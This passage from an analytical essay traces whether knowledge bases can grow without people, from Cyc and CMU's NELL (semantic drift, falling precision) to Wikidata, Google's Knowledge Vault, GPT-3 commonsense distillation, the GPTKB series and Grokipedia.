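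Evidence on that claim had arrived by then. Researchers had turned pairs of sentences like the one about the police and the demonstrators, which Lenat often cited as a sign of real understanding, into a test called the Winograd Schema Challenge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), by Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and colleagues, reported that language models with extra training on such problems had scored above 90 per cent by 2019. Those scores undermine the argument that statistics about words can't resolve these questions, which had been one of the main reasons for building Cyc by hand. They don't prove that the models have common sense, since a program may find other ways to the answer.

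Liu also argued from how well neural networks predict text, but less convincingly. A random string of letters and spaces takes about 4.75 bits per character to record, because each character has 27 possibilities. English takes about 0.8 bits if one exploits all its regularities, and Liu put neural networks at about 1.0. They therefore capture roughly 95 per cent of the regularity, and Liu found it hard to believe that they do this without understanding anything. But most of that regularity is spelling, grammar and stock phrases. The remaining 0.2 bits per character add up to 20 bits in a sentence of 100 characters, and choosing between the police and the demonstrators takes only one bit. A program could therefore make serious mistakes about meaning in every sentence and still do very well on this measure.

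### What language models settle

A language model starts with random settings and no hand-entered assertions. During training, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. The training software compares this with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the settings to make that word slightly more likely next time. The model can learn something from "Termites eat wood" without first understanding it, whereas Cyc had to choose the right concepts, relation and context before it had a useful assertion.

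The success of this method refutes the claim that a program must have a large store of common sense before it can learn from text. It also refutes the general form of the circularity argument, though the narrower form still applies to Cyc, which had to interpret a sentence correctly before it could learn from it. Lenat was right that the quantity of knowledge matters, since the models needed enormous amounts of text. But nobody had to write that text for them in a formal language, and the leading models did not begin by importing Cyc, although Hanson had expected serious attempts at AI to do so.

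Yudkowsky was closer to right about the importance of a learning method than about meaningless symbols. A language model receives words as arbitrary numbers, so it starts in much the position he thought hopeless, yet it learns a great deal from how the numbers occur together. It meets his test of regeneration in one respect, because if someone deleted what it had learned about horses, the same training procedure could restore that knowledge from the same text.

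The models also have a source of corrections, because each next word shows whether the last prediction was good. These corrections come from text, so a program evidently doesn't need a body to learn a lot about the world. But they reflect what people wrote, whether or not it was true, so a model trained on text that repeats a false founding date a thousand times will learn to predict that date.

It is hard to say whether Cyc was held back most by its logical language, its lack of a learning method or its lack of corrections, because language models differ from Cyc in all three ways and also used far more text and computing power. Their success shows that learning from text doesn't require explicit logic, but somebody might still find a good way to learn assertions in logic.

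For nearly forty years, Cyc's staff read English, worked out what it meant and entered the result in CycL, work that Lenat and Marcus hoped a language model would help with. The staff were slow, but they were probably better translators than any program of the time, and Cyc still did not begin to learn on its own from what they gave it. An accurate machine translator would let Cycorp add hundreds of millions of assertions cheaply and find out whether Cyc had been too small. If Cyc still couldn't improve its own reading at that size, poor translation could no longer explain the failure.

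## Did programs that read the web keep learning on their own?

While Cycorp was testing its web tools, other researchers were trying to do without a large hand-built knowledge base. They gave a program a short list of categories, a few examples of each, and as many web pages as they could store. They relied on similar phrases recurring across the web. A program that finds "the mayor of Pittsburgh" and "Pittsburgh and other cities" on thousands of pages can classify Pittsburgh as a city without parsing any sentence in full. It can then use the same phrasing to find cities the researchers didn't list.

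This avoids much of the circle between reading and understanding, because one misread sentence hardly matters when hundreds of others report the same fact. But the method works best on things people mention often, which rules out most common sense.

Oren Etzioni's group at the University of Washington built two well-known systems of this kind. KnowItAll, from 2004, put the name of a category into general phrases such as "cities such as ___", collected whatever filled the blank, and used search-engine counts to judge which answers were correct. TextRunner, from 2007, needed no list of categories or relations. It went through a large collection of pages once and recorded triples of words such as (Edison, invented, phonograph). These triples can cover almost any subject, but they are pieces of text rather than assertions in an ontology. Before a program can reason with them, some other source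 has to supply the fact that "invented" and "was the inventor of" mean the same thing.

### Feigenbaum's challenge and DARPA's program

In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (2003) still held that a large knowledge base was the central part of an intelligent system. He complained that machine learning had done almost nothing to help build such a knowledge base. The field had moved towards statistics, while Cyc's staff kept encoding concepts one by one.

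He challenged researchers to enter a novice's knowledge of a subject by hand, for instance from an introduction to molecular biology, and then write a program that would read the next textbook and add to that knowledge. People could answer the program's questions and correct its misunderstandings, but their changes could make up no more than ten per cent of the knowledge base. Reaching the level of a college major or a master's degree would count as progress. The final test was whether a member of the National Academy could tell the program from a colleague in the same field. After that, the program would keep up with new research by reading, with less help.

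Feigenbaum equated the ten per cent limit with a tenfold saving in labour. The saving is that large only if people can find the faulty tenth without checking the rest. Cycorp found that checking a simple fact took about 6 seconds and entering one by hand took about 40. At those speeds, checking every fact and entering a tenth by hand would take about 10 seconds per fact, a fourfold saving. With either saving, his challenge required crossover and a good deal of competence, but not unattended growth.

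Feigenbaum also described a "Grand Vision" of distilling the whole web into a knowledge base. The plan relied on people too, since web page owners would label their own text in a formal language and editors would examine the combined result. He expected to know within ten years whether it would work.

In 2009 DARPA, which had also paid for TextLearner, began the much larger Machine Reading Program. Strassel, Adams and colleagues (2010) wrote in *The DARPA Machine Reading Program* that the goal was to make the world's text available for formal reasoning "with little human intervention". Programs would learn to read from a few examples, then read whatever they needed to answer a question. Three teams built reading systems, while another chose the texts, wrote the questions and built model reasoning systems for the reading systems to work with. Defense Industry Daily's *Can DARPA Teach Machines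 to Read?* reported contracts of $29.7 million for the research company BBN and $23.7 million for IBM. The face value of those two contracts alone was slightly more than Cyc had cost by 2001.

*Machine Reading*, a project page from UTCS Artificial Intelligence, a participating laboratory at the University of Texas, says the program aimed for success on a particular task that required some of the knowledge in a text, rather than trying to capture all of that knowledge in a general logical form. This is a sensible way to run an evaluation, but a system could pass without building a knowledge base that made the next text easier to read.

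Israel (2015), who led the team at SRI, a research institute in California, recalled in *Machine Reading* that the research program was meant to last five years but lasted only three. He did not explain why it ended early, and the teams' overall scores are hard to find, so there is too little evidence to call the program a failure or a success. Carnegie Mellon University published much more about its own reading software, which it kept running for years.

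### How NELL learned

Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) in January 2010. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its two daily tasks: extracting more facts from the web and learning to read better than it had the day before. The second task makes NELL a more direct test of Lenat's expectation than the web trials Cycorp published.

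People wrote NELL's starting ontology, which had 123 categories, such as city and scientist, and 55 relations, such as which team an athlete plays for. They supplied 10 to 15 examples of each and a few general phrases for finding members of a category. NELL also had 500 million web pages, from which the group had extracted two billion sentences.

Four components looked for new facts in different ways:

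- The pattern learner found phrases that tend to surround known members of a category. For beverages it learned "cup of aromatic X".
- The list reader searched the web for a few known members and looked for lists and tables containing them. The other entries were likely to belong to the same category.
- The word-form classifier looked at the phrase itself. It learned that names ending in "peak" are often mountains, and that words ending in "-ism" may be art movements.
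- The rule learner looked for regularities among facts NELL already had. One of its rules was that an athlete who plays for a team probably belongs to that team's league.

The facts they proposed were only candidates. The pattern learner gave each of its candidates a probability of 1 − 0.5ᶜ, where c is the number of accepted phrase patterns that had found it. One pattern gives 0.5, and four give about 0.94. The list reader used the same formula but counted page layouts instead.

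Another program, the Knowledge Integrator, then selected which candidates to promote to beliefs. It accepted a candidate if one component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several components had proposed it with less confidence. In the next round, the components retrained themselves on the larger set of beliefs and searched again. This early version of NELL never withdrew a belief it had accepted.

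Carlson and colleagues knew that a program that learns from its own output can go wrong. To limit the errors, they used coupling constraints, rules that link what the program learns about one category to what it learns about others. The ontology might specify that a city is not a person, that every athlete is a person, and that the relation "plays for" holds between an athlete and a team. If NELL has already recorded Angela Merkel as a person, the Integrator will not accept her as a city.

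The constraints also helped the program choose patterns. Suppose the pattern learner finds the names of capitals in "spoke to X", because journalists write that one government "spoke to Washington". Names already listed as people, such as Merkel, also appear in place of X. Because the constraint says that a person can't be a city, each of these names counts as a negative example without anyone having to label it, and the learner can drop the pattern as too general.

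Strict constraints can make a program reject true facts. In the 2010 version of NELL, categories applied to strings of words, so if the program had accepted "Lincoln" as a person, it could not also accept Lincoln, Nebraska, as a city. Later versions separated names from the things they refer to and treated most constraints as preferences that strong evidence could override.

### How a category drifts

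Carlson and colleagues describe a real mistake in the category of baked goods. The rounds below are simplified, and the last two are hypothetical.

1. NELL correctly believes that cookies are baked goods.
2. The pattern learner finds that "cookies" often comes before "are enabled in", and takes this as a sign of baked goods. The pattern leads it to "persistent cookies", which are files that websites store on a visitor's computer. The word-form classifier has learned that phrases ending in "cookies" are baked goods, so it agrees. NELL accepts persistent cookies as a baked good.
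3. The pattern learner now looks for phrases around "persistent cookies" and finds "delete X from your browser". This leads it to "temporary files".
4. With temporary files among its examples, the word-form classifier begins to favour phrases ending in "files". NELL accepts log files and image files.

This is semantic drift. At each step NELL applies the same procedure that correctly found other baked goods, but by the fourth round it is collecting things unrelated to baking.

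Requiring components to agree was supposed to prevent this. If two components each make a mistake one time in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same candidate only one time in 25. But the pattern learner and the word-form classifier had both learned from "cookies", so their agreement on "persistent cookies" added much less evidence than it seemed to.

A coupling constraint could stop the drift in the third round if the ontology had a category of computer files that excluded baked goods, and if NELL had already put "temporary files" in it, but somebody would have to think of adding that category. Mitchell's group later found the same problem with "machine learning author", a category that NELL filled with computer scientists from other fields. They thought NELL would learn the category better if they added neighbouring ones, such as authors on human-computer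 interaction, to supply negative examples. Adding categories is much less work than typing in their members, but a person still has to notice where the program is going wrong.

### The first 67 days

In its first reported run, NELL completed 66 rounds in 67 days and accepted 242,453 beliefs. About 95 per cent of these placed something in a category (for example, BMX bicycling is a sport), and the rest were relations between two things. Human judges checked a random sample of 100 beliefs from each third of the run. The last column of the table shows the number of beliefs multiplied by their estimated precision.

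| Rounds | Beliefs accepted | Precision | Correct beliefs implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 79,700 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 55,300 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 43,400 |

Overall precision was 74 per cent, but it fell from 90 to 57 per cent over the run. NELL accepted beliefs at a fairly steady rate throughout, while the number of correct ones fell by almost half and the number of wrong ones nearly quadrupled. Samples of 100 have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the fall in precision.

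The decline varied by category. Every record label in the judges' samples was correct, and so were all but one of the scientists. Card games fell from 40 per cent correct to 20 and then to none, partly because the web is full of casino spam. In the last third of the run, NELL accepted 2,472 card games, including "deposit casino bonuses free online list". That was more than twice as many as in the first two thirds combined. An inaccurate category can grow faster than an accurate one because there are many more wrong answers to find.

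Carlson and colleagues called the results promising and a significant step towards a never-ending learner. They said precision fell because NELL learned the easiest facts first and because its mistakes led it to make more. They proposed having people spend 10 to 15 minutes a day correcting it. During this run, people had only approved or rejected the rules it learned, which took a few minutes every ten rounds.

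People approved a surprisingly high 92 per cent of NELL's rules, while 7.5 per cent of Cycorp's machine-made rules were correct as they stood. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because NELL's rules were allowed exceptions and the reviewers worked quickly. Only about one in eight of the approved rules produced a candidate that no other rule had found.

### Seven more years

*Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) covers NELL's first 58 months. An expanded article with the same title (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) continues the account to July 2017.

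| | 2010 run | November 2014 | July 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds completed | 66 | 886 | 1,064 |
| Categories | 123 | 280 | 293 |
| Relations | 55 | 327 | 461 |
| All beliefs, including doubtful ones | – | about 89 million | about 117 million |
| High-confidence beliefs | 242,453 | about 2 million | 3.81 million |

The 242,453 "beliefs" reported for NELL in 2010 were candidates it had accepted. The later totals, including the figure of 117 million, count every statement to which it assigned some level of confidence. Only about 3 per cent of the 117 million, or 3.81 million, met a standard like the one used in 2010, so 3.81 million is the figure to compare with 242,453.

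In 2015 Mitchell and colleagues observed that NELL was adding high-confidence beliefs more slowly than before. It had found nearly all the world's countries in its first few hundred rounds, and in other categories it had already found the members that people often mention. Its list of emotions had started with gladness and loneliness, and it was now adding "cavilingness" and "incredible lightness".

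Growth then picked up again. By the published counts, NELL gained about 34,000 high-confidence beliefs a month up to November 2014 and about 57,000 a month over the next 32 months. During those months the group gave NELL a new component based on neural networks and, in 2017, more than doubled the stored text to 1.2 billion pages. The ontology also gained more than a hundred relations. Any of these changes could have raised the rate, so the faster growth isn't clear evidence that what NELL had already learned was helping it learn more.

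NELL did have a way to propose relations. For each pair of categories, a program looked for sentences that mentioned a known member of each. If NELL already listed Prozac as a drug and migraines as a disease, the program could use the sentence "Prozac may cause migraines". It then grouped similar phrases and proposed each group as a possible relation, in this case that a drug has a side effect. Earlier knowledge thus made new knowledge possible. After the researchers added a relation between items of clothing that go together, NELL found thousands of instances of it, including a tuxedo jacket and a tie.

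A person still had to approve each proposed relation, and by 2018 only 62 had entered the ontology this way. The total number of relations had risen by 406, so most of the others presumably came from people. A newer tool proposed 86,000 groups of verbs as possible relations, more than NELL's software and hardware could handle. The researchers considered asking NELL's Twitter followers to pick the interesting ones.

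People also corrected NELL's beliefs, nearly always by marking wrong ones. They had made 85,088 corrections by late 2014, or about 1,467 a month. Members of the project made most of them in the first two years, and visitors to NELL's website later took over much of the work. At half a minute each, the corrections would have taken one person about four months of full-time work, which is little for a base of two million high-confidence beliefs.

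The last dated count of NELL's beliefs in these publications is from 10 July 2017. Carnegie Mellon University's *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural Language* (October 2017), a final report to the project's military funders, described the program as still operating, as did the 2018 article. None of these publications gives a date when the program stopped.

### Did NELL read better as it grew?

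Mitchell's group tested this in a way that Cycorp had not. They took copies of the knowledge base from different points in NELL's history, trained NELL afresh on each, and had it extract facts from the same body of text. They then checked by hand about 11,000 of its predictions across 31 categories and relations. They left out predictions on which NELL had received human feedback, because the later copies would have had some of the answers.

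The later copies generally did better. NELL's precision on its ten most confident predictions in each category or relation had reached 85 per cent by November 2014. The group also scored the top thousand predictions by mean average precision, which is higher when correct predictions come near the top of the list. According to the report to the funders, this score rose from 0.30 when the grant began in 2012 to 0.55 at the end.

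This is better evidence for Lenat's idea than anything from Cyc. Most of the comparison used the same text, so a larger web can't fully explain the improvement. Only the tests for 2015 and 2016 used the web as it was in those years.

But each copy contained the corrections people had made up to that point as well as what NELL had taught itself, and correcting one belief can improve predictions about others. During rounds 100 to 166, NELL received 31 per cent of all the feedback it had ever had. The copy from round 166 scored better on the top ten predictions than those from rounds 261 to 731, and Mitchell and colleagues thought the burst of feedback had probably given it a temporary boost. If so, much of the benefit faded when people gave less feedback. But accuracy later rose while the amount of human feedback fell, so corrections can't be the whole explanation.

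The ideal experiment would have been to run two copies of NELL from the same starting point, one with corrections and one without. This would have needed little more than computer time and the judges' work, and it would have given good evidence of whether NELL was really learning on its own.

NELL relied on shallow evidence from many pages, but Carnegie Mellon also built a separate system, micro-NELL, that tried to use NELL's knowledge to analyse individual sentences in depth. In "Mary caught the butterfly with the spots", for example, it had to decide whether the spots belonged to the butterfly or were something Mary used to catch it. The group reported improvements over earlier methods on such problems, and a neural network that could consult NELL's beliefs set new records for finding entities and events in a standard collection of texts. These results support Lenat's view that background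 knowledge helps a program read, although NELL had collected most of its knowledge from the web rather than having it entered by hand. They don't show that the improved reader then enlarged the knowledge base without supervision.

### Consistent or correct?

Mitchell and colleagues described several of NELL's limits. It used a fixed procedure for finding noun phrases, which learning could not change, and it could not reason about time or space. Its ability to monitor its own progress was very weak. They also identified a problem for any program of this kind: "An autonomous learning agent can never truly perceive whether it is correct". It can only check whether its beliefs agree with each other and with what it reads. In the baked-goods example, every new belief agreed with the earlier ones.

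Members of the group found a partial solution. Suppose three extractors classify phrases as city names or not. They are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of the time. The first and third agree 66 per cent of the time, and the second and third agree 62 per cent of the time.

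A program that knows only these agreement rates can work backwards to the accuracies. Let xᵢ be twice an extractor's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing at random gives 0. For any pair, twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their two values:

- x₁x₂ = 0.48
- x₁x₃ = 0.32
- x₂x₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives x₁² = 0.64, so x₁ is 0.8 and that extractor's accuracy is 90 per cent. The calculation uses no labelled examples and assumes only that the extractors do better than chance and make independent mistakes.

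NELL's extractors did not make fully independent mistakes, and a shared mistake looks like agreement between two accurate extractors. The group developed a version that assumes only that independent mistakes are more likely. On 15 of NELL's categories, its estimates were within 0.01 of the true accuracy on average. With estimates this good, NELL might have been able to detect that its card games category had become unreliable and stop adding to it. By 2018, the group had tested the method but had not yet made it part of NELL's routine.

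### How far NELL got

NELL almost certainly passed crossover for simple facts, at least if we leave out the researchers' work on the software. Reviewers working at Cycorp's speed of 609 judgements an hour could have checked all 242,453 beliefs from the 2010 run in about 400 hours. This would have left about 178,000 correct facts, at roughly 8 seconds of review each. Cycorp's best tool took about 9 seconds per fact, but people had to write its search phrases for each relation, whereas NELL learned its own from a dozen examples.

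NELL did not manage to keep learning on its own. The 2010 run came close to a fair test because people only reviewed rules, and after two months 43 per cent of the new beliefs were wrong. NELL's most confident predictions became much better in later years, but people were correcting it throughout. A precision of 85 per cent would also be too low for long chains of reasoning, and it applied only to the top ten predictions in each category or relation.

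NELL did not grow unattended, so its growth was not self-sustaining either. In the 2010 run, each batch of correct beliefs was smaller than the one before, as we would expect if each correct belief led to fewer than one new correct belief on average. The later tests suggest that what NELL learned helped it read, but they measured the quality of its predictions, not how many new correct beliefs each old one made possible.

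Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless considered NELL a success as an early case study, and I think they were right. They pointed out that Lenat never ran AM or EURISKO for a sustained period because he expected them to reach a plateau quickly. NELL ran for more than seven years, and during that time its knowledge base kept growing and its reading improved. It avoided a plateau partly because people kept giving it new things to learn. The group started it on categories and relations alone, then added the search for rules and new relations once it was competent at those. NELL could not have made that decision itself. In 2015, for example, it was still searching for new countries after a year without finding a useful one.

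## Do today's large knowledge bases grow without people?

NELL's 3.8 million high-confidence beliefs are far fewer than the statements in Wikidata, a free knowledge base that volunteers run alongside Wikipedia. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, put Wikidata at about 1.62 billion statements on 113 million subjects. Cyc is also smaller, with 30 million rules at Liu's latest count, but most Wikidata statements are far simpler than a Cyc rule.

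*Machine Knowledge*, a survey of the field by Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues (2021), says that the old hope of giving computers broad knowledge had become practical because programs could now build knowledge bases automatically. It also says that large companies' private bases cover ten to a hundred times as many things as the public ones. "Automatically" can mean several things, so this may not be what Lenat predicted, although it sounds similar.

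### Volunteers, imports and scripts

DBpedia and YAGO, two of the largest public knowledge bases, take most of their facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata. A Wikipedia article about a town usually has an infobox, a panel of basic facts that an editor fills in. The builders of the knowledge base write a rule that connects the infobox's "mayor" field to a relation in their ontology, and a script applies the rule to every town, so one rule can yield thousands of assertions. But when a town elects a new mayor, somebody has to edit the article before the script can extract the new name.

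Adding facts with scripts is very cheap. Hu and colleagues cite an estimate of $2 to $6 per statement for handwritten knowledge bases and 1 to 15 cents for script-filled ones. Liu's totals for Cyc come to nearly $7 per rule. Scripts therefore long ago passed crossover, the point where adding facts automatically costs less than adding them by hand, for facts that somebody had already put in an infobox.

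Freebase grew in a similar way. The company Metaweb opened it in 2007 as a database that anyone could edit, and imported much of its content from Wikipedia and open catalogues such as MusicBrainz, which lists recordings. Google bought Metaweb in 2010 and used Freebase to help build the Knowledge Graph, which supplies the panels of facts in its search results. In December 2014 Google announced that it would close Freebase. The site stopped taking edits the following spring, and the service ended in 2016.

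When Google closed Freebase, it offered the contents to Wikidata and built a tool that let Wikidata's volunteers approve or reject the statements one at a time. The closure was a business decision, so it doesn't prove that Freebase could never have grown without people, but Google's plan for keeping the knowledge in use still relied on another group of volunteers.

In 2014 Wikidata's founder, Denny Vrandečić, and his colleague Markus Krötzsch reported that bots made about 90 per cent of the site's edits. These bots are scripts that volunteers write for repetitive jobs, such as copying a catalogue of asteroids. The volunteer chooses the catalogue and decides how its columns match Wikidata's relations. The high share of bot edits therefore shows that scripts save volunteers a lot of typing, but it is very little evidence about whether Wikidata can learn.

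*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) reports 45.5 million entries for scholarly articles and 77.3 million for everything else. On these figures, 37 per cent of the entries describe academic papers, whose titles, authors and dates a script can copy from existing records. The paper dates the counts to July 2026 but cites a page consulted in August 2025, so they may be a year older.

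Vrandečić saw a connection with Cyc. In *Doug Lenat (1950-2023)*, an obituary on his website Simia, he recalled feeling that he was "channeling Lenat" when he talked about knowledge bases that anyone can edit. He added that his own projects carefully avoided Lenat's much more ambitious goals.

### Google's Knowledge Vault

Google's researchers came closer to those goals with Knowledge Vault, which Xin Luna Dong and colleagues described in 2014. Four programs extracted candidate facts from the web, using sentences, tables, page layout, and labels that site owners had added for search engines. Other programs used only Freebase to estimate how likely each candidate was to be true. For example, if Freebase lists two people as parents of the same child, they are more likely than most pairs to be married. A final program combined all this evidence into a probability for each candidate.

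Dong and colleagues used Freebase as the answer key for training that final program. If Freebase gave Honolulu as somebody's birthplace, a candidate that gave Chicago counted as false. If Freebase gave no birthplace, they left any candidate birthplace for that person out of the training.

Knowledge Vault held 1.6 billion candidate facts. About 324 million were rated at least 70 per cent likely to be true, including 271 million rated at least 90 per cent likely. The design supports Lenat's view that stored knowledge can help a program judge what it reads. But that knowledge came from Freebase's volunteers and imports, as did the relations and the training answers. The method also needs more evidence from the web for an unusual fact than for an ordinary one.

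Google never announced a product based on Knowledge Vault, and as far as outsiders know, it remained a research project. Later researchers asked a language model for facts instead of extracting them from web pages.

### Common sense from GPT-3

West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, asked GPT-3 for the common sense that writers leave out. They started with ATOMIC, a hand-built collection of statements about everyday events and their causes and effects. One entry records that being restrained could stop X from attacking Y. The researchers worked in three stages:

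1. They chose 100 well-written events from ATOMIC and showed GPT-3 ten of them at a time, as a numbered list for it to continue. This produced 165,000 different events, compared with 6,200 in ATOMIC.
2. For each event, a smaller version of GPT-3 completed seven kinds of statement, such as what X needed beforehand or would want afterwards. Each prompt included ten worked examples. Removing duplicates and fragments left about 6.5 million statements.
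3. People judged 10,000 of these statements. The researchers used the verdicts to train another language model, the critic, to predict which statements people would reject, and then removed those.

They paid three people to judge each statement in a separate sample. The table gives the share that the judges accepted.

| Collection | Statements | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC, written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% |
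| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% |
| GPT-3, lightest filter | 5.1 million | 88.4% |
| GPT-3, strictest filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% |

The critic caught errors such as the statement that X, who failed to find his shirt, is wearing a shirt. If the samples are typical, the strictest filter removed about 1.15 million of the 1.2 million statements that judges would have rejected, along with about 2.7 million acceptable ones. That is a reasonable trade when new statements cost so little. West and colleagues estimated that the whole unfiltered collection cost about $6,000 and the much smaller human one $40,000.

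These results count against Lenat's belief that people would have to type in common sense. West and colleagues agreed that the kind of knowledge in ATOMIC does not appear in a simple form in natural text. Yet GPT-3 could produce it after training on text, presumably because a model has to learn some of what writers assume to predict their stories well.

The method is more limited than the table suggests. All seven kinds of statement concern people's actions, motives and reactions, and West and colleagues left physical and temporal common sense for later work. Their judges agreed with each other only moderately. The statements are also English phrases joined by labelled relations, so a program can't chain them as Cyc chains its rules.

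Although a hundred hand-entered events from ATOMIC led to 165,000, the examples mainly showed GPT-3 what form its answers should take. The model's knowledge came from earlier training on text that people wrote, and generating 6.5 million statements added nothing to that knowledge.

The researchers did use the statements to train a much smaller model, based on GPT-2. When they gave it events from ATOMIC that it had not trained on, judges accepted 87.5 per cent of its answers, compared with 73.3 per cent for GPT-3, which had generated the statements. Without the critic, the small model scored 78.4 per cent, so much of its gain on this narrow task came from the human judgments used to train the critic. West and colleagues did not use the small model to generate the next collection, so their experiment doesn't show whether a second round would have improved on the first.

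### Asking a model for everything

A group led from Dresden first built GPTKB in 2024, applying the idea to encyclopedic facts. The group wanted to find out what a language model knows without choosing the topics in advance. They began with one name, Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who in 1945 imagined a machine for linking documents.

The program asks the model for facts about Bush as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. One triple might give his affiliation as MIT. The model then picks out the objects that name particular things, and the program queries it about each one. A query about MIT brings in more people and places. From Bush, the program reached Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three. Early attempts digressed into translations and facts about words, so Hu and colleagues restricted the queries to named things.

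They stopped the first run after ten rounds. It had taken 27 hours and queried 5.8 million names, half of which produced no answer. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's second version, built with a stronger model. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, August 2026) describes the third, which ran for 70 days.

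| | GPTKB, 2024 | GPTKB v1.5, 2025 | GPTKB 2.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Things described | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost | $3,500 | about $14,000 | $6,992 |
| Judged true | 31% | 75% | 94.5% |
| Judged false or implausible | 8% | about 20% | 3% |

The rest of each sample, 61 per cent of the triples in 2024, was plausible but unconfirmed. The bottom rows exaggerate the improvement because the group changed how it checked the triples. For the first two versions, another language model checked each triple against five search results. For GPTKB 2.0, people checked a sample of 200 triples against the web, so the margin of error is about three percentage points.

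An automatic judge rated 92.8 per cent of a larger sample of statements from GPTKB 2.0 as "true". *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reported that this fell to 80 per cent when the judge could not see the knowledge base's description of each subject. Part of that fall must come from ambiguity. GPTKB 2.0 has 309 faculties called simply "Faculty of Law", and a statement about one of them is hard to confirm if the judge doesn't know which university it belongs to.

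Ghosh and colleagues, who are members of the group, audited version 1.5 and found that it listed William McKinley, the president who died in 1901, as the current representative of an Ohio congressional district. Only 16 per cent of its statements about marriages had a matching statement for the other spouse. When they asked GPT-4.1 to supply the missing statement in 100 cases, it gave the right name in nine and usually made one up. Cyc would need only one rule to fill these gaps, since marriage always holds in both directions. That is a good argument for the sort of hybrid Lenat and Marcus proposed, though the rule would also duplicate every false statement about a marriage.

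### Does the questioning ever end?

The group chose when to stop the first two full runs. GPTKB 2.0 averages 38.4 triples for each thing queried, which implies about a million queries, but it contains the names of 1.6 million things. The program therefore seems to have stopped with some 600,000 names not yet queried.

Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested whether a run limited to a small subject would end by itself. The subjects were ancient Babylon, the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40 index of German shares. With GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts, all 30 runs in the basic setting ended. A typical run on Babylon took three hours and produced about 1,670 names and 11,700 triples before there was nothing new to ask about.

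Other models never finished. After 96 hours, Llama 4 Scout was still running and had produced 2.5 million triples on ancient Babylon, most of them invented. Its entries strayed as far off topic as Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947. A smaller model called Teuken kept adding a syllable to the name of a Babylonian king, and the program counted each longer version as a new person. Even GPT-4.1-mini failed to finish when the prompts were in Italian, German or French. It kept rewording old entries, so that "government of Elam" led to "government of Elam during the Babylonian period".

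These runs fit the earlier model of growth, in which b is the number of further correct additions that each correct addition makes possible. In the runs that ended, each name led on average to fewer than one new name, so the total levelled off. The endless runs show explosive growth only if one counts incorrect entries, which b excludes, so neither kind of run was self-sustaining. A full run on every subject might last much longer before growth stopped, but the experiments don't show how long.

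Even a run that ends leaves out some of what the model could have produced. When Giordano and Razniewski repeated the Babylon run, about a third of the names matched exactly between any two attempts, and nearly 60 per cent had at least a close match in meaning. Some of the difference was in wording, but some was obscure material that appeared in one run and not another.

GPTKB 2.0 does use what it already contains to interpret new facts, as Lenat expected a knowledge base to do. Suppose the language model lists "Munich" as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric. The program looks up similar names in the base, finds a description of Munich as the capital of Bavaria, and gives it to the model, which classifies the work as a separate entry. The model then writes a description of the new entry, a film, to help with later mentions. The older method, which matched names by spelling, gave the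 eurozone 365 members. The new one gives it 30, and the true figure is 21.

Filing facts also took less work as the base grew. The program stores decisions that have come up many times, and Hu and colleagues reported that reusing them let it skip queries for 1.2 million objects, with the savings rising steadily. Lenat had claimed that each new fact in Cyc took less work than the last, and this result gives that idea some measured support. But the stored decisions only helped the program decide where a fact belonged, and couldn't help GPT-5.1 produce a fact it had never learned.

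Keeping such a base up to date is harder. Of the 2024 deaths that version 1.5 recorded, very few fell in June or later, because GPT-4.1's training data ended at the start of that month. The obvious remedy is to repeat the whole process with a newer model. Hu and colleagues considered searching the web only for facts that had changed, but wrote in 2024 that identifying them "essentially requires an oracle".

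WiNELL, a 2025 system named in honour of NELL, addresses part of this problem for Wikipedia. Its language-model agents search for news about an article's subject and draft changes to the article, adding facts that are new to it and possibly to the model. Human editors then review the drafts, so WiNELL could greatly reduce the work of maintaining articles but would still need people.

### An encyclopedia with a model as editor

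Elon Musk's company xAI went further with Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia it launched on 27 October 2025. A language model, Grok, writes the articles and decides on corrections. Grokipedia isn't a knowledge base in the strict sense, because its articles are prose and not assertions in a formal language.

Much of Grokipedia's first edition came from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all of its 885,279 articles and found that 56 per cent carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice also contained copied text. The entry for an Indian power station repeated Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996". Triedman worked part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, the commercial arm of Wikipedia's parent foundation, but the two did this study independently and published their data.

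The articles that Grok rewrote more freely were longer, and their sources were often worse. Wikipedia's editors keep a blacklist of sources they consider especially unreliable. Triedman and Mantzarlis found at least one of these sources in 5.5 per cent of Grokipedia's articles and 0.6 per cent of the matching Wikipedia articles. Among the articles without the Wikipedia notice, the figures were 11.7 and 0.9 per cent. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, while the matching Wikipedia articles never did.

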